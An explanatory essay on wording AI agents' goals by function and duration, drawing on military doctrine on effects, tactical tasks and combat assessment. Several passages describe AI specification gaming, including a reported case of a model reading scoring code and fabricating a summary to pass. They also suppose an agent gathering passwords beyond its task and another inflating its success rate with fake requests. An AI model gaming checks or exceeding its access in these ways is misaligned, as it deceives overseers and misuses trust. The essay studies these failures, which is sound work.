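# Specifying goals for AI agents by function and duration instead of physical end state

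## What does it mean to state a goal by function and duration?

A functional goal is about what a thing must be able, or unable, to do, whatever its physical condition. An end-state goal is met if the world is in a certain physical or recorded state when somebody checks. "The bridge is down" is an end-state goal. "No vehicle can cross the river here before Friday" is a functional goal with a duration, and a commander could achieve it by demolishing the bridge, parking a lorry across it or posting guards.

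Many military orders state goals by function. The wording matters for artificial intelligence (AI) agents because an agent can meet an objective literally but miss its purpose, or meet it only until the check ends.

### Agents, rewards and specification gaming

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that make it more likely to reach a goal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses a similar definition. Many agents are large language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's objective is whatever its developers or users set it to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the objective is a reward, a number that the agent receives from its environment and learns to maximize by trial and error. What people want is often hard to turn into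 a number, so developers reward a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it.

Specification gaming is meeting the stated objective in a way its author did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot-arm task in which the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an odd solution that a weaker one would have missed.

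Models game their specifications after training as well as during it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In tests of leading models across eight settings, every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates matter less now than the spread across settings. Specification is still an open problem. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists "fundamental limitations" in specification and warns that small errors can have unacceptable results even with a single user whose preferences are clear and fixed.

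### Why armies fix the meaning of words

Military doctrine is the body of principles, methods and vocabulary that an armed force teaches its members and expects them to use in operations. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) describes Army doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgment. Most of it is guidance that commanders adapt to circumstances, but soldiers must use its terms exactly as the Army defines them.

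The U.S. Army expects shared definitions to make orders clearer and shorter, and operations more precise. An order may pass hurriedly through several levels of command to people who have no chance to ask what it meant. If they have all learned the same definition, a single word can replace a paragraph of explanation.

The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) lists 27 "tactical mission tasks", verbs with defined meanings that tell a unit what it must accomplish. A unit that *blocks* an enemy force denies it one route but leaves it free to go any other way, while a unit that *fixes* an enemy force keeps it from moving in any direction. A subordinate who blocked the enemy's reserve when ordered to fix it could let the reserve go around the position and join the battle. Both tasks usually last for a period that may end with an event instead of at a clock time, as in the manual's sample order to "fix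 the enemy reserve force until OBJECTIVE FALON is secured".

Some of the 27 verbs, such as *bypass*, describe only what the friendly unit does. The U.S. Army cautions that such tasks rarely make a mission clear enough, and wants them accompanied by a purpose. The purpose is the reason for the task, and it lets the person carrying it out judge cases nobody foresaw.

### One goal in three wordings

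Suppose a small clinic takes appointments through a website. Patients send booking requests, a program handles them, and a database on an ageing server holds the records. The clinic wants to move to a new server, and its manager hands the job to an AI agent that can log in to both machines. The manager could word the goal in three ways:

- as an action: "Run the migration script."
- as an end state: "The new database contains all records."
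- as a function held over a period: "At least 95% of booking requests succeed throughout the next 72 hours."

With the action wording, the agent has done its job once the script has run, even if the script copied only half the records. An agent that follows instructions extremely literally would stop there. Gabriel distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends, and reports a fairly clear consensus among AI researchers against extremely literal agents.

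The end-state wording is an improvement, since the manager can compare the two databases and the agent can either repair the script or write another. But the clinic wants the database only for what it lets people do, such as book appointments. Engineers distinguish specification, which defines the behaviour they want from a system, from validation, which checks whether that definition meets the needs of the people concerned. A full database on the new server could satisfy the specification and still fail validation if patients were unable to book.

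The functional wording doesn't mention the database, so the agent may copy the records in any order, do the work at night, or keep the old server running as a fallback. The goal now has a degree (95%) and a duration (72 hours), though the manager could just as well end the duration with an event, such as the close of the first full week on the new server. However, an agent that left the whole service on the old machine might easily meet this goal. The manager would therefore have to state it together with the task of moving or the reason for the move, much as an army pairs a task with a purpose.

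Engineers who run large online services already write goals of this kind. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook on running them, explains that teams often define availability as the share of well-formed requests that succeed. The team sets a target for this measure and specifies how, and over what interval, to average it. Google advises against insisting on 100%, because doing so slows change and can lead to expensive, over-cautious designs. It also recommends starting with what users care about instead of what is easy to measure, but notes that the available measure is sometimes only a proxy. For example, a server can log a quick response while a fault in the web page keeps the user waiting.

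So a functional goal still relies on proxies. The averaging period also matters. If requests arrive evenly, a target averaged over the whole 72 hours could be met even if the clinic's service failed completely for more than three and a half hours, and "throughout" suggests that the manager means something stricter.

### Literal and short-horizon satisfaction

The end-state wording allows two failures that are easy to confuse. One is literal satisfaction, in which the agent meets the words of the goal, or the measure, but not the purpose. For example, the agent might copy every record to the new server, but in a format that the booking program cannot read. A count would show no records missing, but no patient could make an appointment.

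Now suppose the agent copies the records properly and bookings work, but it puts the new database in temporary storage that the hosting company clears every night. The manager checks at noon, finds all the records and signs off the job. By morning the database is empty. This is short-horizon satisfaction, in which the goal holds when somebody checks it but stops holding afterwards. A trial booking at noon would have exposed the unreadable format but not the temporary storage, because the service did work at noon. To catch the storage problem, the manager would have needed to find out how long the storage would keep the data, or to go on checking.

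Neither failure requires the agent to intend to cheat. The agent may not know about the nightly clearing, and the definition used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues depends on what the developers and users intended, with no condition about the agent's motives. Some of the behaviour they recorded does look deliberate. In their data-entry setting, a model had to complete a set of tasks and save the answers, but the file for one task was empty. The prompt included a note that the check covered only whether each task had an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring code, and made up a summary in the format the code would accept.

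Human organisations can reach an end state and lose the function even when nobody games the goal. In April 2018, TSB, a British retail bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its data to a new computer platform. According to the Bank of England, the data migrated successfully, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal business until December, about eight months after the data had moved. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. They faulted the bank's planning and its control of a supplier, not the wording of a goal, so the case is not evidence that a functional goal would have prevented the disruption.

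### Two meanings of "time-bounded"

"Time-bounded" can refer to a goal's duration or to the agent's horizon. Duration is how long the effect must last, such as the clinic's 72 hours or the period for which a unit must fix an enemy reserve. The horizon is how far into the future results still affect what the agent chooses now.

A goal's duration is separate from the agent's horizon. In reinforcement learning, developers influence the horizon when they decide how long each training run lasts and how much weight later rewards carry. Gabriel quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook account, in which the agent's sole objective is the total reward it receives "over the long run". The length of that run depends on the developers' choices.

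The duration in the clinic manager's goal may be longer or shorter than the agent's own horizon. If the agent's horizon ends with the noon check, it has no reason of its own to keep bookings working into the third day, even with "72 hours" in the goal, unless something it will receive before noon depends on that. An agent with a horizon of several years could take on the same goal and use the three days to collect passwords and access rights for later jobs, because the stated duration doesn't limit what the agent aims for afterward.

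### The question

*How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017), which connected military command with machine goals, predicted that intelligent machines would keep to formally stated goals. It also predicted that people would find it infuriating to be so precise, because they tend to be vague about what they intend and leave assumptions unspoken. This has held up only in part. Today's language-model agents accept vague requests in ordinary words, so people can skip the precision, and the agent fills in whatever they left unsaid.

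*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent* (2022) starts from "commander's intent", a leader's statement of what an operation has to accomplish. The paper represents intent as a set of goals and constraints, and trains a language model to infer both from strategies that people described in plain language. It does not compare military doctrine's definitions of effects with specification gaming, and no published work seems to do so.

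The usual way to repair a bad end-state goal is to add conditions. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the block line up with the blue one, and they remark that it is easy to miss a condition. The clinic's manager could likewise require that the records be readable, the website be connected to the new database, and the storage be permanent, but would probably forget something too. A functional goal replaces much of that list with a single condition.

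Doctrine often states effects by what something must be able or unable to do, to what degree and for how long. Stating AI agents' objectives this way would help if it left them fewer ways to satisfy an objective only literally, or only until somebody had checked. Functional wording still has loopholes, since an agent told to keep 95% of booking requests succeeding could send the clinic's website thousands of easy requests itself to raise the success rate.

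## How does military doctrine define effects?

US doctrine defines an effect as a change in a target's physical or behavioural state that results from an action or another effect. The definition comes from *Joint Publication 3-60*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on choosing and engaging targets, which all the US armed services share. It covers more than loss of function. A commander could order a physical change, such as the collapse of a bridge, or a behavioural one, such as a convoy turning back.

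The definition of a target puts more weight on function. A target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might attack or otherwise act against. Planners describe its physical features, such as size and location. They also assess what percentage of its function remains, whether something else could perform that function, whether the enemy could restore it, and how long the target would take to become operational again. An effect on a function therefore has a level (how much of the function the target loses), a duration, and a recovery (what has to happen before the function returns).

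Physical features are easier to work with because people or sensors can generally detect them, while functional features are "often difficult to discern". Human organisations can also satisfy an order literally without achieving its purpose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that if an order does not clearly link the effect to the objective, a mission can hit the right target at the right time and still not achieve the objective.

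### Level and time in cyberspace

US joint doctrine for cyberspace operations includes level and time in its definitions of effects. In the 2018 edition, *deny* means making a target function inaccessible, inoperable or unavailable "by a specified level for a specified time". If users cannot log in to a mail server, for example, they lose its function even though the server is running normally.

The doctrine divides denial into three actions:

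- To *degrade* a target is to deny access to it, or its operation, to a level expressed as a percentage of capacity. The order gives the level, and can give a time if the commander needs one.
- To *disrupt* a target is to deny it completely but temporarily. The order normally gives a start and a stop time. Disruption is the special case in which the level of degradation is 100%.
- To *destroy* a target is to deny it completely and irreparably.

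Suppose an enemy depot's ordering system can handle 1,000 requests an hour. An order to degrade it by 60% would mean cutting that to 400. The percentage is the share of capacity removed, which is clear only from the definition of *disrupt*, where 100% means complete denial. The definition of *degrade* alone could also be read as the share that should remain. An order to disrupt the system from 02:00 to 06:00 would mean stopping it from handling any requests for those four hours.

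*Destroy* also has a time limit. Given enough time and resources, the enemy can reconstitute many targets, meaning restore them to working strength. The doctrine therefore defines destruction relative to the length of the conflict, and "irreparably" means beyond repair for as long as it matters to the campaign. The depot's system would count as destroyed if the enemy could not bring it back before the war ended, even if engineers rebuilt it a year later.

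An order to degrade may have no duration at all. Even with a duration, it can be ambiguous in the same way as the clinic's averaged booking target. Degrading the depot's system by 50% for two hours could mean halving its capacity throughout, or stopping it completely for one hour and leaving it alone for the other. The second kind of attack might have little effect if the depot could send all its urgent orders in the undisturbed hour.

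The phrase about level and time predates the 2018 edition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) quotes it from an earlier edition, where it applied to "a target" rather than "a target function". The later definition of *deny* therefore refers to what the target does, although the definitions of *degrade*, *disrupt* and *destroy* still refer to the target itself.

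The Defense Department revised the doctrine again in December 2022. The new edition is unclassified, but according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023), only people with the department's access cards can read it, so the public cannot check directly whether it keeps the 2018 wording. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-12, Cyberspace Operations* records that the service has aligned its terminology with that edition, but does not give the definitions of the denial terms.

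### Eight tactical tasks

Soldiers on the ground can rarely state an effect as a percentage of capacity. The US Army's *FM 3-90* (2023), the tactics manual that lists 27 mission tasks, states most levels in words. The table shows eight of these tasks and describes each function as what the enemy can no longer do.

| Task | What the enemy cannot do | Level | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
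| Suppress | Accomplish its mission with a force or weapon system | Degraded, with no stated threshold | Temporary, with no stated length | Returns without reconstitution once the suppressing effects lift or shift |
| Neutralize | Interfere with an operation | Incapable of interfering | Commander specifies a time or an event | May return when the enemy replaces casualties or repairs damage, or when the neutralizing effort lifts |
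| Destroy | Fight effectively as a force, or perform any function as a combat system | Combat-ineffective, or total loss of function for a system | Until reconstitution or rebuilding | Requires reconstitution of a force, or complete rebuilding of a system |
| Fix | Move from a specific location | No movement in any direction | A specific period, which may end with an event | Not stated |
| Block | Enter an area or use an avenue of approach | No access by that route, with other directions open | Normally a set time or until an event | Not stated |
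| Interdict | Use an area or route freely | Prevented, disrupted or delayed; the order must give the exact effect | The order must give a length of time or an event | Not stated |
| Retain | Occupy or use terrain | No occupation or use | Commander specifies a time or an event | Not stated |
| Secure | Damage or destroy a force, facility or place | No overrunning, direct fire or observed indirect fire | Commander states a time or an event | Not stated |

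The first three tasks differ in how the enemy recovers. A suppressed machine-gun crew can fire again as soon as the shelling stops or moves elsewhere, but a destroyed crew cannot fight again until its army finds new people and a new gun. A *neutralized* enemy may become effective again either through repairs or because the friendly force has stopped what it was doing. A commander who neutralizes a gun by jamming its communications has to keep jamming for as long as the effect is needed, while one who damages the gun has to estimate the recuperation time, or how long the enemy will take to repair or replace it.

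The other five tasks mostly deny the enemy an opportunity without reducing its strength. A blocked battalion, for example, can use the road once the blocking unit leaves. This may be why the definitions do not mention recovery. The duration sets how long the friendly unit must continue the task. An order to block a road until Friday is not complete on Wednesday, even if the road has been quiet.

Several of the definitions leave the method open. The US Army does not require a unit to occupy the terrain it retains. A unit that secures a base need not occupy the surrounding area if it can otherwise keep the enemy from occupying or firing on the base. A unit told to *control* an area must keep enemy ground forces from moving through it, while a unit told to *secure* the area must also keep them from firing into it. A commander can therefore choose the verb according to how much protection the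 place needs, without specifying a number.

These meanings differ between manuals, so a precise definition is of little use if the reader applies one from a different manual. In cyberspace doctrine, *disrupt* means to deny completely for a limited time. For the US Army, it means to upset an enemy's formation or tempo so that the enemy attacks too early or in pieces, though the enemy may keep much of its strength. Similar verbs are also common in civilian writing on computer security. In *Detect, Deny, Degrade, Disrupt, Destroy, Deceive*, Grant explains that they denote defensive action against an intruder in that field and asks whether they also suit offensive operations.

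### Endings that depend on an event

In the sample order quoted earlier, a unit has to fix the enemy's reserve until friendly forces have secured an objective called FALON, so the task lasts as long as the attack does. If the planner had written "until 14:00" instead and the attack ran two hours late, the unit would be free to release the reserve just when it could do the most harm. If the attack succeeded early, the unit would have to keep fixing the reserve after that was no longer necessary.

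An event is harder to recognise than a time on a clock. The unit fixing the reserve may be too far away to see FALON and would need to be told that it is secure. Somebody also has to judge whether it meets the definition of "secure", which is another of the 27 tasks and depends on whether the enemy can still overrun the objective or bring direct or observed indirect fire onto it. If the attack fails, FALON may never be secured, and the unit's order would then stay in force until a commander changed it.

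Cyberspace doctrine sets a similar end point for some defensive actions. When US forces act outside their own networks to stop malicious activity, their countermeasures normally end when the threat stops. These countermeasures also typically affect the malicious activity and leave the systems behind it alone. The end of the threat limits how much the defenders do as well as how long they continue. If an attacker paused, the defenders would still have to judge whether the threat had stopped or would resume.

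### What changed between 2013 and 2023

The US Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013) sorted most tasks into actions by friendly forces, such as *seize* and *clear*, and effects on enemy forces, such as *fix* and *neutralize*. *Retain* and *secure* were listed as actions even though their definitions depended on what the enemy had to be kept from doing, so the two categories did not cleanly separate functional goals from other goals. The 2023 manual has a single alphabetical list.

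Some definitions became stricter and others looser. In 2013 an order to interdict had to give either a duration or the exact effect, and now it has to give both. The definition of *suppress* became looser. It used to mean making an enemy unit or weapon perform "below the level needed to accomplish its mission", which gave commanders a threshold to test against. The current definition refers to degrading it "from accomplishing its mission", which a reader could take to include making the mission harder without preventing it. *Fix* used to mean preventing the enemy from moving any part of its force. The newer definition refers only to the enemy moving, so it is less clear whether a commander has fixed a reserve of 600 soldiers if 40 of them slip away.

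The Army also dropped *defeat* from the list. An enemy was defeated when it had "temporarily or permanently" lost the physical means or the will to fight, and could no longer interfere to a significant degree. This goal was functional but loose, because it allowed any duration and left planners to decide what counted as significant. The US Army listed some visible signs of defeat, such as mass surrenders or the abandonment of large quantities of equipment.

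The sample order for fixing a reserve also changed. The 2013 version described FALON as "the decisive operation", so the subordinate knew why the reserve had to stay where it was. The current version omits that description.

### NATO's looser wording

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) gives the alliance's members a common procedure for choosing and engaging targets, but its glossary does not define *suppress*, *neutralize* or *destroy*. Its definition of a target covers any area, object, person or group on which forces could create a physical or psychological effect. The United States recorded a formal reservation and kept its own narrower definition, in which a target must perform a function for the threat.

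The manual includes a sample planning table for targets that need an immediate response, with a short code for each desired effect. "Kill capabilities" and "prevent use" refer to a loss of function, while "kill destroy" refers to the object itself. For an enemy's national leaders, the planner would accept either capturing them or limiting their ability to control their forces. The table has columns for who may approve the attack, how much risk is acceptable and how much collateral damage commanders have authorised, but none for the level or duration of the effect. The codes come from a separate NATO directive, which may define them more exactly.

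NATO is stricter about limits on its own forces. A commander's restriction on attacking a valid target must state precisely what forces may not do, for how long, and who may lift the restriction.

### Where the pattern breaks

The Army defines the task *destroy* partly in physical terms, rather than only by function and duration. The unit has to make the enemy force ineffective by physical means. A combat system such as a tank is destroyed only when it is so badly damaged that it would have to be completely rebuilt to work again. A tank that is useless for a week because it ran out of fuel has not been destroyed. For a whole force, the test is closer to function, and the damage needed varies with the unit's type, discipline and morale.

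*Seize* and *clear* are tasks that concern ground. A unit seizes an area by taking possession of it with overwhelming force, so the definition specifies the method as well as the result. The definition is also partly functional, because the enemy must no longer be able to place direct fire on the objective. To clear an area, a unit eliminates all enemy forces in it by destroying them, capturing them or making them withdraw. The commander can limit this to forces above a stated size. Neither definition specifies a duration. A unit that clears a village at noon has completed its task even if the enemy returns at midnight, which is short-horizon satisfaction unless someone also has orders to retain or secure the village.

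Other tasks describe an action without specifying its effect. *Attack by fire* means engaging the enemy from a distance without closing in, and the commander who assigns it must also state the desired effect, such as *neutralize* or *fix*. Durations can also be optional. For *contain*, which means keeping an enemy force within an area, the commander may set limits by either geography or time.

Doctrine therefore mixes kinds of goal. The manuals give no general rule for choosing between them, but the definitions suggest one. Functional goals with a duration suit effects that support another operation. The US Army describes both *fix* and *interdict* as supporting efforts, and the enemy's reserve matters only during the main attack. Goals about ground suit cases when the friendly force needs the place itself, for example to move through it or build up strength there. Physical destruction makes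 sense when the enemy would otherwise recover too soon, or when the commander cannot spare a unit to keep up the pressure.

Effects also differ in the resources they require. Destroying an enemy force takes far more resources than disrupting it, and clearing an area takes more than containing the enemy inside it. But maintaining a functional effect can require many troops. After the Allies liberated most of France in 1944, German forces still held several fortified ports, and isolating each German division took about one Allied division. An enemy without adequate supplies takes fewer troops to hold. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, a single Israeli division isolated Egypt's 3rd Army. The US Army treats such isolation as a temporary measure that gives the attacker time. Once commanders decide to destroy an encircled force, the Army wants them to do so quickly and free their units for use elsewhere.

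## How do armed forces check that a function has been lost, and how well has it worked?

A drone photo can show that a headquarters has had its roof blown off, but not whether the staff are still sending orders from the basement. US forces therefore infer what a target can no longer do partly from its physical damage. They call the whole process combat assessment.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) divides combat assessment into three parts. Battle damage assessment estimates what an attack did to its target, collateral damage assessment covers unintended harm to nearby people and property, and munitions effectiveness assessment covers how well the weapons performed. Any of the three may lead to a recommendation to attack again. The Joint Chiefs revised the instruction in 2021, and the worked examples below come from the revised edition. Students still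 learn the method in a five-day course, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026).

### From damage to function

In battle damage assessment, analysts first use images, video and crew reports to estimate the physical damage to each part of the target. They then assess functional damage, which is how much of its job the target can no longer do, and estimate the recuperation time. Finally, they consider the target system, which is the larger network the target belongs to. For example, losing one radar may make little difference to an air-defence network if neighbouring radars can cover the gap.

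Analysts also rate their confidence as "confirmed", "probable" or "possible". When they compare the result with what the commander wanted, they can judge it "achieved", "not achieved" or "unknown". "Unknown" is useful because it stops them from counting a lack of evidence as success (or as failure, which could send a crew back to a target that no longer matters).

The 2021 edition gives the example of an attack meant to cut a building's power for 24 hours. The attack destroys the building's generator, and analysts confirm this. If the building has no backup, the function is lost. If it has two backup generators, the functional damage is only light, although the physical damage is the same. Analysts therefore can't distinguish these cases by examining the destroyed generator alone.

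The 24-hour requirement makes the judgement harder still. Two hours after the attack, the analyst can only predict that the enemy will need at least another 22 hours to repair or replace the generator. If a lorry arrives with a new one that evening, an early verdict of "achieved" will be wrong, which is another case of short-horizon satisfaction. The analyst could keep watching the building instead, but that takes up a drone or satellite that other units may need.

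### Performance and effectiveness

US doctrine distinguishes measures of performance, which show whether a unit carried out its task, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether its actions have moved conditions towards the result the commander wanted. Because the second kind tracks change, it normally requires several observations over time.

In the generator example, the number of bombs that hit the generator is a measure of performance, and the number of hours the building goes without power is a measure of effectiveness. Destroying the generator falls between the two, because it is a physical result rather than a record of effort, but the commander wanted it only because it was supposed to cut the power.

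Measures of performance are attractive because a unit can collect them itself, quickly and with little doubt. An air force knows how many sorties it flew yesterday, but it may wait days to learn how they affected the enemy's fuel supply, and even then a shortage might have other causes. Staffs who need a number for the morning briefing are therefore likely to have far more figures on performance than on effectiveness.

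### Recovery and spare parts

Reporting a single recuperation time can mislead planners. In another of the manual's cases, a target needs 30 days to recover fully but only 3 days to return to half capacity. A planner who was given only the 30-day figure and assumed steady repairs would expect half capacity on day 15, which is 12 days too late. Which figure matters depends on the level set in the order. If the target must stay below full capacity for two weeks, no further attack is needed, but keeping it below half capacity for that long requires another attack by about day 3.

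The estimate of recuperation time depends not only on the machinery but also on choices the enemy hasn't made yet. Repair crews may work through the night, take parts from a less important site, or decide that the building isn't worth repairing.

The manual distinguishes between elements in series and elements in parallel. Elements are in series when the function needs all of them, as when electricity passes from a generator through a transformer and then a switchboard. Losing any one stops the function. Elements are in parallel when each can do the work alone, as with the backup generators. The function continues, perhaps at a lower level, until the last one is lost.

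If three elements that carry a flow have capacities *a*, *b* and *c*, they can carry min(*a*, *b*, *c*) in series and *a* + *b* + *c* in parallel. Suppose a fuel depot has two pumps that can each move 60 tonnes an hour, and lorries that can take away only 70 tonnes an hour. Losing one pump halves the pumping capacity but cuts deliveries by only about 14%, from 70 tonnes an hour to 60.

The arrangement of equipment also affects how sure an analyst can be that a building has lost power. Suppose the building has three generators, any one of which could power it alone, and the analyst is 90% sure that each one has been destroyed. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all three are destroyed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the building relied on a generator, a transformer and a switchboard in series, the same 90% confidence in each would make it 99.9% likely that the power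 was off, because only one of the three judgements would need to be correct.

These odds reverse when the goal is to keep a function going. Patients can book only if the clinic's website, booking program and database all work, so a manager who was 90% sure of each one would be only 73% sure that patients could book. But the manager can check directly by making a trial booking. Commanders can seldom test an enemy's equipment so directly.

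### Tanks in Iraq and Kosovo

The 1991 Gulf War severely tested these methods. The United States and its allies bombed Iraqi forces for about six weeks. They planned to start the ground war once the air attacks had weakened Iraq's army enough, and one rough goal was to destroy 50% of its ground equipment.

The staff of General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, estimated that air attacks had destroyed 388 tanks in three Republican Guard divisions. A congressional study compared this estimate with a postwar analysis of aerial photographs and found it too high by at least 100% and perhaps 134%, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*. That implies a true number of about 166 to 194. With the same error across the whole Iraqi army, a reported loss of 50% would have meant a real loss of 21% to 25%. The congressional report called the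 assessment of tank damage the intelligence community's "greatest failure" of the war, according to the Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993).

Some of the error came from pilots' claims. The A-10, a slow attack aircraft, had no gun camera to verify its pilots' reports, so Army intelligence officers at first counted 75% of the kills they claimed. CIA officials with access to satellite photographs complained that this was still far too high, and by the end of the war the official tally included only a third of the claims. Counting a fixed share of claims may make the total more accurate, but it cannot be used to identify which tanks still work.

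Damage could also be hard to see in the photographs. A modern guided weapon can destroy a tank and leave only a small entry hole, so the wreck may look intact from above. The Christian Science Monitor also reports that the US Navy was still looking for a way to tell in real time whether its anti-radar missiles had worked. These missiles home in on a radar's signal. If the signal stops, the missile may have hit the radar, or the operators may have switched it off. Either result is good enough for an aircraft passing overhead as long as the radar stays silent, but a planner who wants to send unprotected aircraft along the same route the next day needs to know which one happened, because operators can switch an intact radar back on.

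The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, studied the air campaign for more than three years. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) compares records of air strikes with the Defense Intelligence Agency's reports on whether fixed targets had lost their function. Those reports were the best available to wartime planners, but did not cover every strategic target. Analysts had generally assessed a target only occasionally, often after several kinds of aircraft had attacked it, so nobody could tell which weapon had caused which damage. In many cases it was unknown whether the attacks had met their objective.

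Pilots told GAO that they could not always tell a tank from a truck, or know whether somebody had already destroyed it. Without timely assessments, crews repeated attacks unnecessarily, which exposed them to danger and used up expensive weapons. On average, the targets that analysts judged destroyed had received more than 11 tons of guided bombs and missiles and 44 tons of unguided ones.

Assessments could also arrive too late to be useful. An after-action report that the US government released through GulfLINK (1996) identifies two purposes for battle damage assessment: deciding at once whether to strike again, and judging over a longer period what the enemy can still do. The system in the Gulf was built for the second purpose and did not support decisions about repeat strikes.

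The coalition still won. The main ground campaign lasted only 100 hours, and GAO credits the air campaign with bringing about the collapse of Iraq's ability to resist. The tank count was wrong by a factor of two or more, but the army's ability to fight, which the count was used to estimate, had fallen far enough. Bombing may have worn down the crews and their supplies in ways that a tank count could not measure. Another possible explanation, given by The Christian Science Monitor, is that the coalition was so much stronger that the count hardly mattered. The newspaper warns that the margin for error might be much smaller in another war.

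NATO had similar trouble in Kosovo in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days with no ground campaign. US officials first said the bombing had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO review that September lowered the figure to 93. The following May, Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14. These figures measure different things, since the NATO reviewers counted strikes that other evidence supported, while the investigators counted wrecks. The Yugoslav army had had time to remove some wrecks, and it had also used decoys. But Yugoslavia had already agreed to withdraw its forces, so here too the political result did not depend on the number of tanks destroyed.

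### Body counts and casualty percentages

The Vietnam War had no clear front lines, so US commanders could not easily measure progress by the ground they held. They used the number of enemy dead instead. Units counted their own kills, and a high count could help an officer's career. In an operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Many of the dead were probably civilians.

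Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed US Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. In *The War Managers* (1977), he reported that 61% thought the body counts were often inflated and only 2% considered them a valid measure of progress. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of the enemy's ability to fight, because it did not account for recuperation, and North Vietnam could replace its losses for years.

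Artillery officers used casualties in a more limited way. *Delivery of Fires*, a chapter of an older US Army field artillery manual, gives casualty figures for neutralization and destruction, two of the tasks in the previous section, but not for suppression. Under its figures, casualties of 10% or more will neutralize a unit, and losses of 30% within a short time will normally destroy it, meaning that it is permanently ineffective.

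These numbers are useful to someone who has to decide quickly how many shells to fire, but they are crude. A battalion might keep fighting after losing 50 drivers and cooks, but losing five commanders and their radio operators could paralyse it for an afternoon. The Army's current tactics manual gives no such percentage for destroying a force.

The gunners rarely counted the casualties, either. They looked up the expected fraction in tables built from test firings, combat data and mathematical models. *Delivery of Fires* warns that the tables give averages and that around half the rounds will do less damage than the tables predict. The method also accounts for soldiers taking cover after the first shells land. For an attacking unit, it assumes that half the soldiers are standing and half are lying down during the first volley, and that all are lying down afterward.

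So the goal changed at each step. The commander wanted an enemy unit unable to interfere. The staff expressed this as a percentage of casualties, and the tables converted that percentage into a number of rounds. The battery could be certain it had fired that many rounds, but it might never learn whether the enemy unit could still interfere.

The Army partly automated this procedure with a computer system called TACFIRE. Staff entered the commander's criteria, including the percentage of effects wanted against each type of target, and the computer applied them to every request for fire as it arrived. It usually used a percentage for exposed soldiers and a number of volleys for hardened targets such as bunkers. The manual tells staff to keep reviewing the criteria as the battle develops, to write new ones for each operation, and to override them by hand in an emergency. It also warns of a tendency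 to "overkill". Destroying a well-protected machine gun, for example, would take an excessive number of high-explosive shells. Smoke followed by direct fire might silence it, but a criterion that rewarded only destruction would miss that option.

### The argument over effects-based operations

Some US Air Force officers proposed planning and assessing whole campaigns by their effects instead of by damage. David Deptula, who had helped plan the 1991 air campaign, made the best-known case for this in *Effects-Based Operations* (2001). He argued that planners should begin with the result they want and use only as much force as it requires. For an air-defence control centre, that might mean doing enough damage to drive the operators out without demolishing the building.

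In February 1991, the planners of the bombing campaign against Iraq received a progress report that listed the electricity objective as unmet, because bombing had not damaged the individual power stations by the required percentage. But the power in Baghdad was already off. Some plant managers had shut down their stations to save them from attack. The campaign had therefore achieved the intended loss of function, with less loss to both sides. This success was fragile, because the managers could switch their stations back on when the bombers left, so in the Army's terms it was closer to suppression than to destruction.

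Deptula went further and proposed effects-based operations as the foundation of US security strategy. Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts and training for all the US armed services, took up the idea and combined it with two methods of its own. Operational net assessment was meant to give commanders a detailed shared picture of an adversary. System-of-systems analysis mapped the adversary's military, political, economic and social systems as a network, so that planners could predict how pressure on one point would affect the others.

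In August 2008 the head of the command, General James Mattis of the Marine Corps, ordered that it "will no longer use, sponsor or export the terms" associated with effects-based operations, as Roosevelt reported in Defense Daily. In his memorandum, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008), Mattis wrote that different interpretations of the concept had caused confusion and that people had "misapplied and overextended" it until it hindered operations.

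*USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* (2008) gives the fuller argument. Mattis objected that the approach assumed war is more predictable than it is, demanded more knowledge of the enemy than anyone could obtain, and encouraged headquarters to manage subordinates too closely. He wanted a return to orders with a clear intent, task and purpose. But he accepted that effects-based methods could work for "closed systems", including targeting problems in which analysts can measure the effects.

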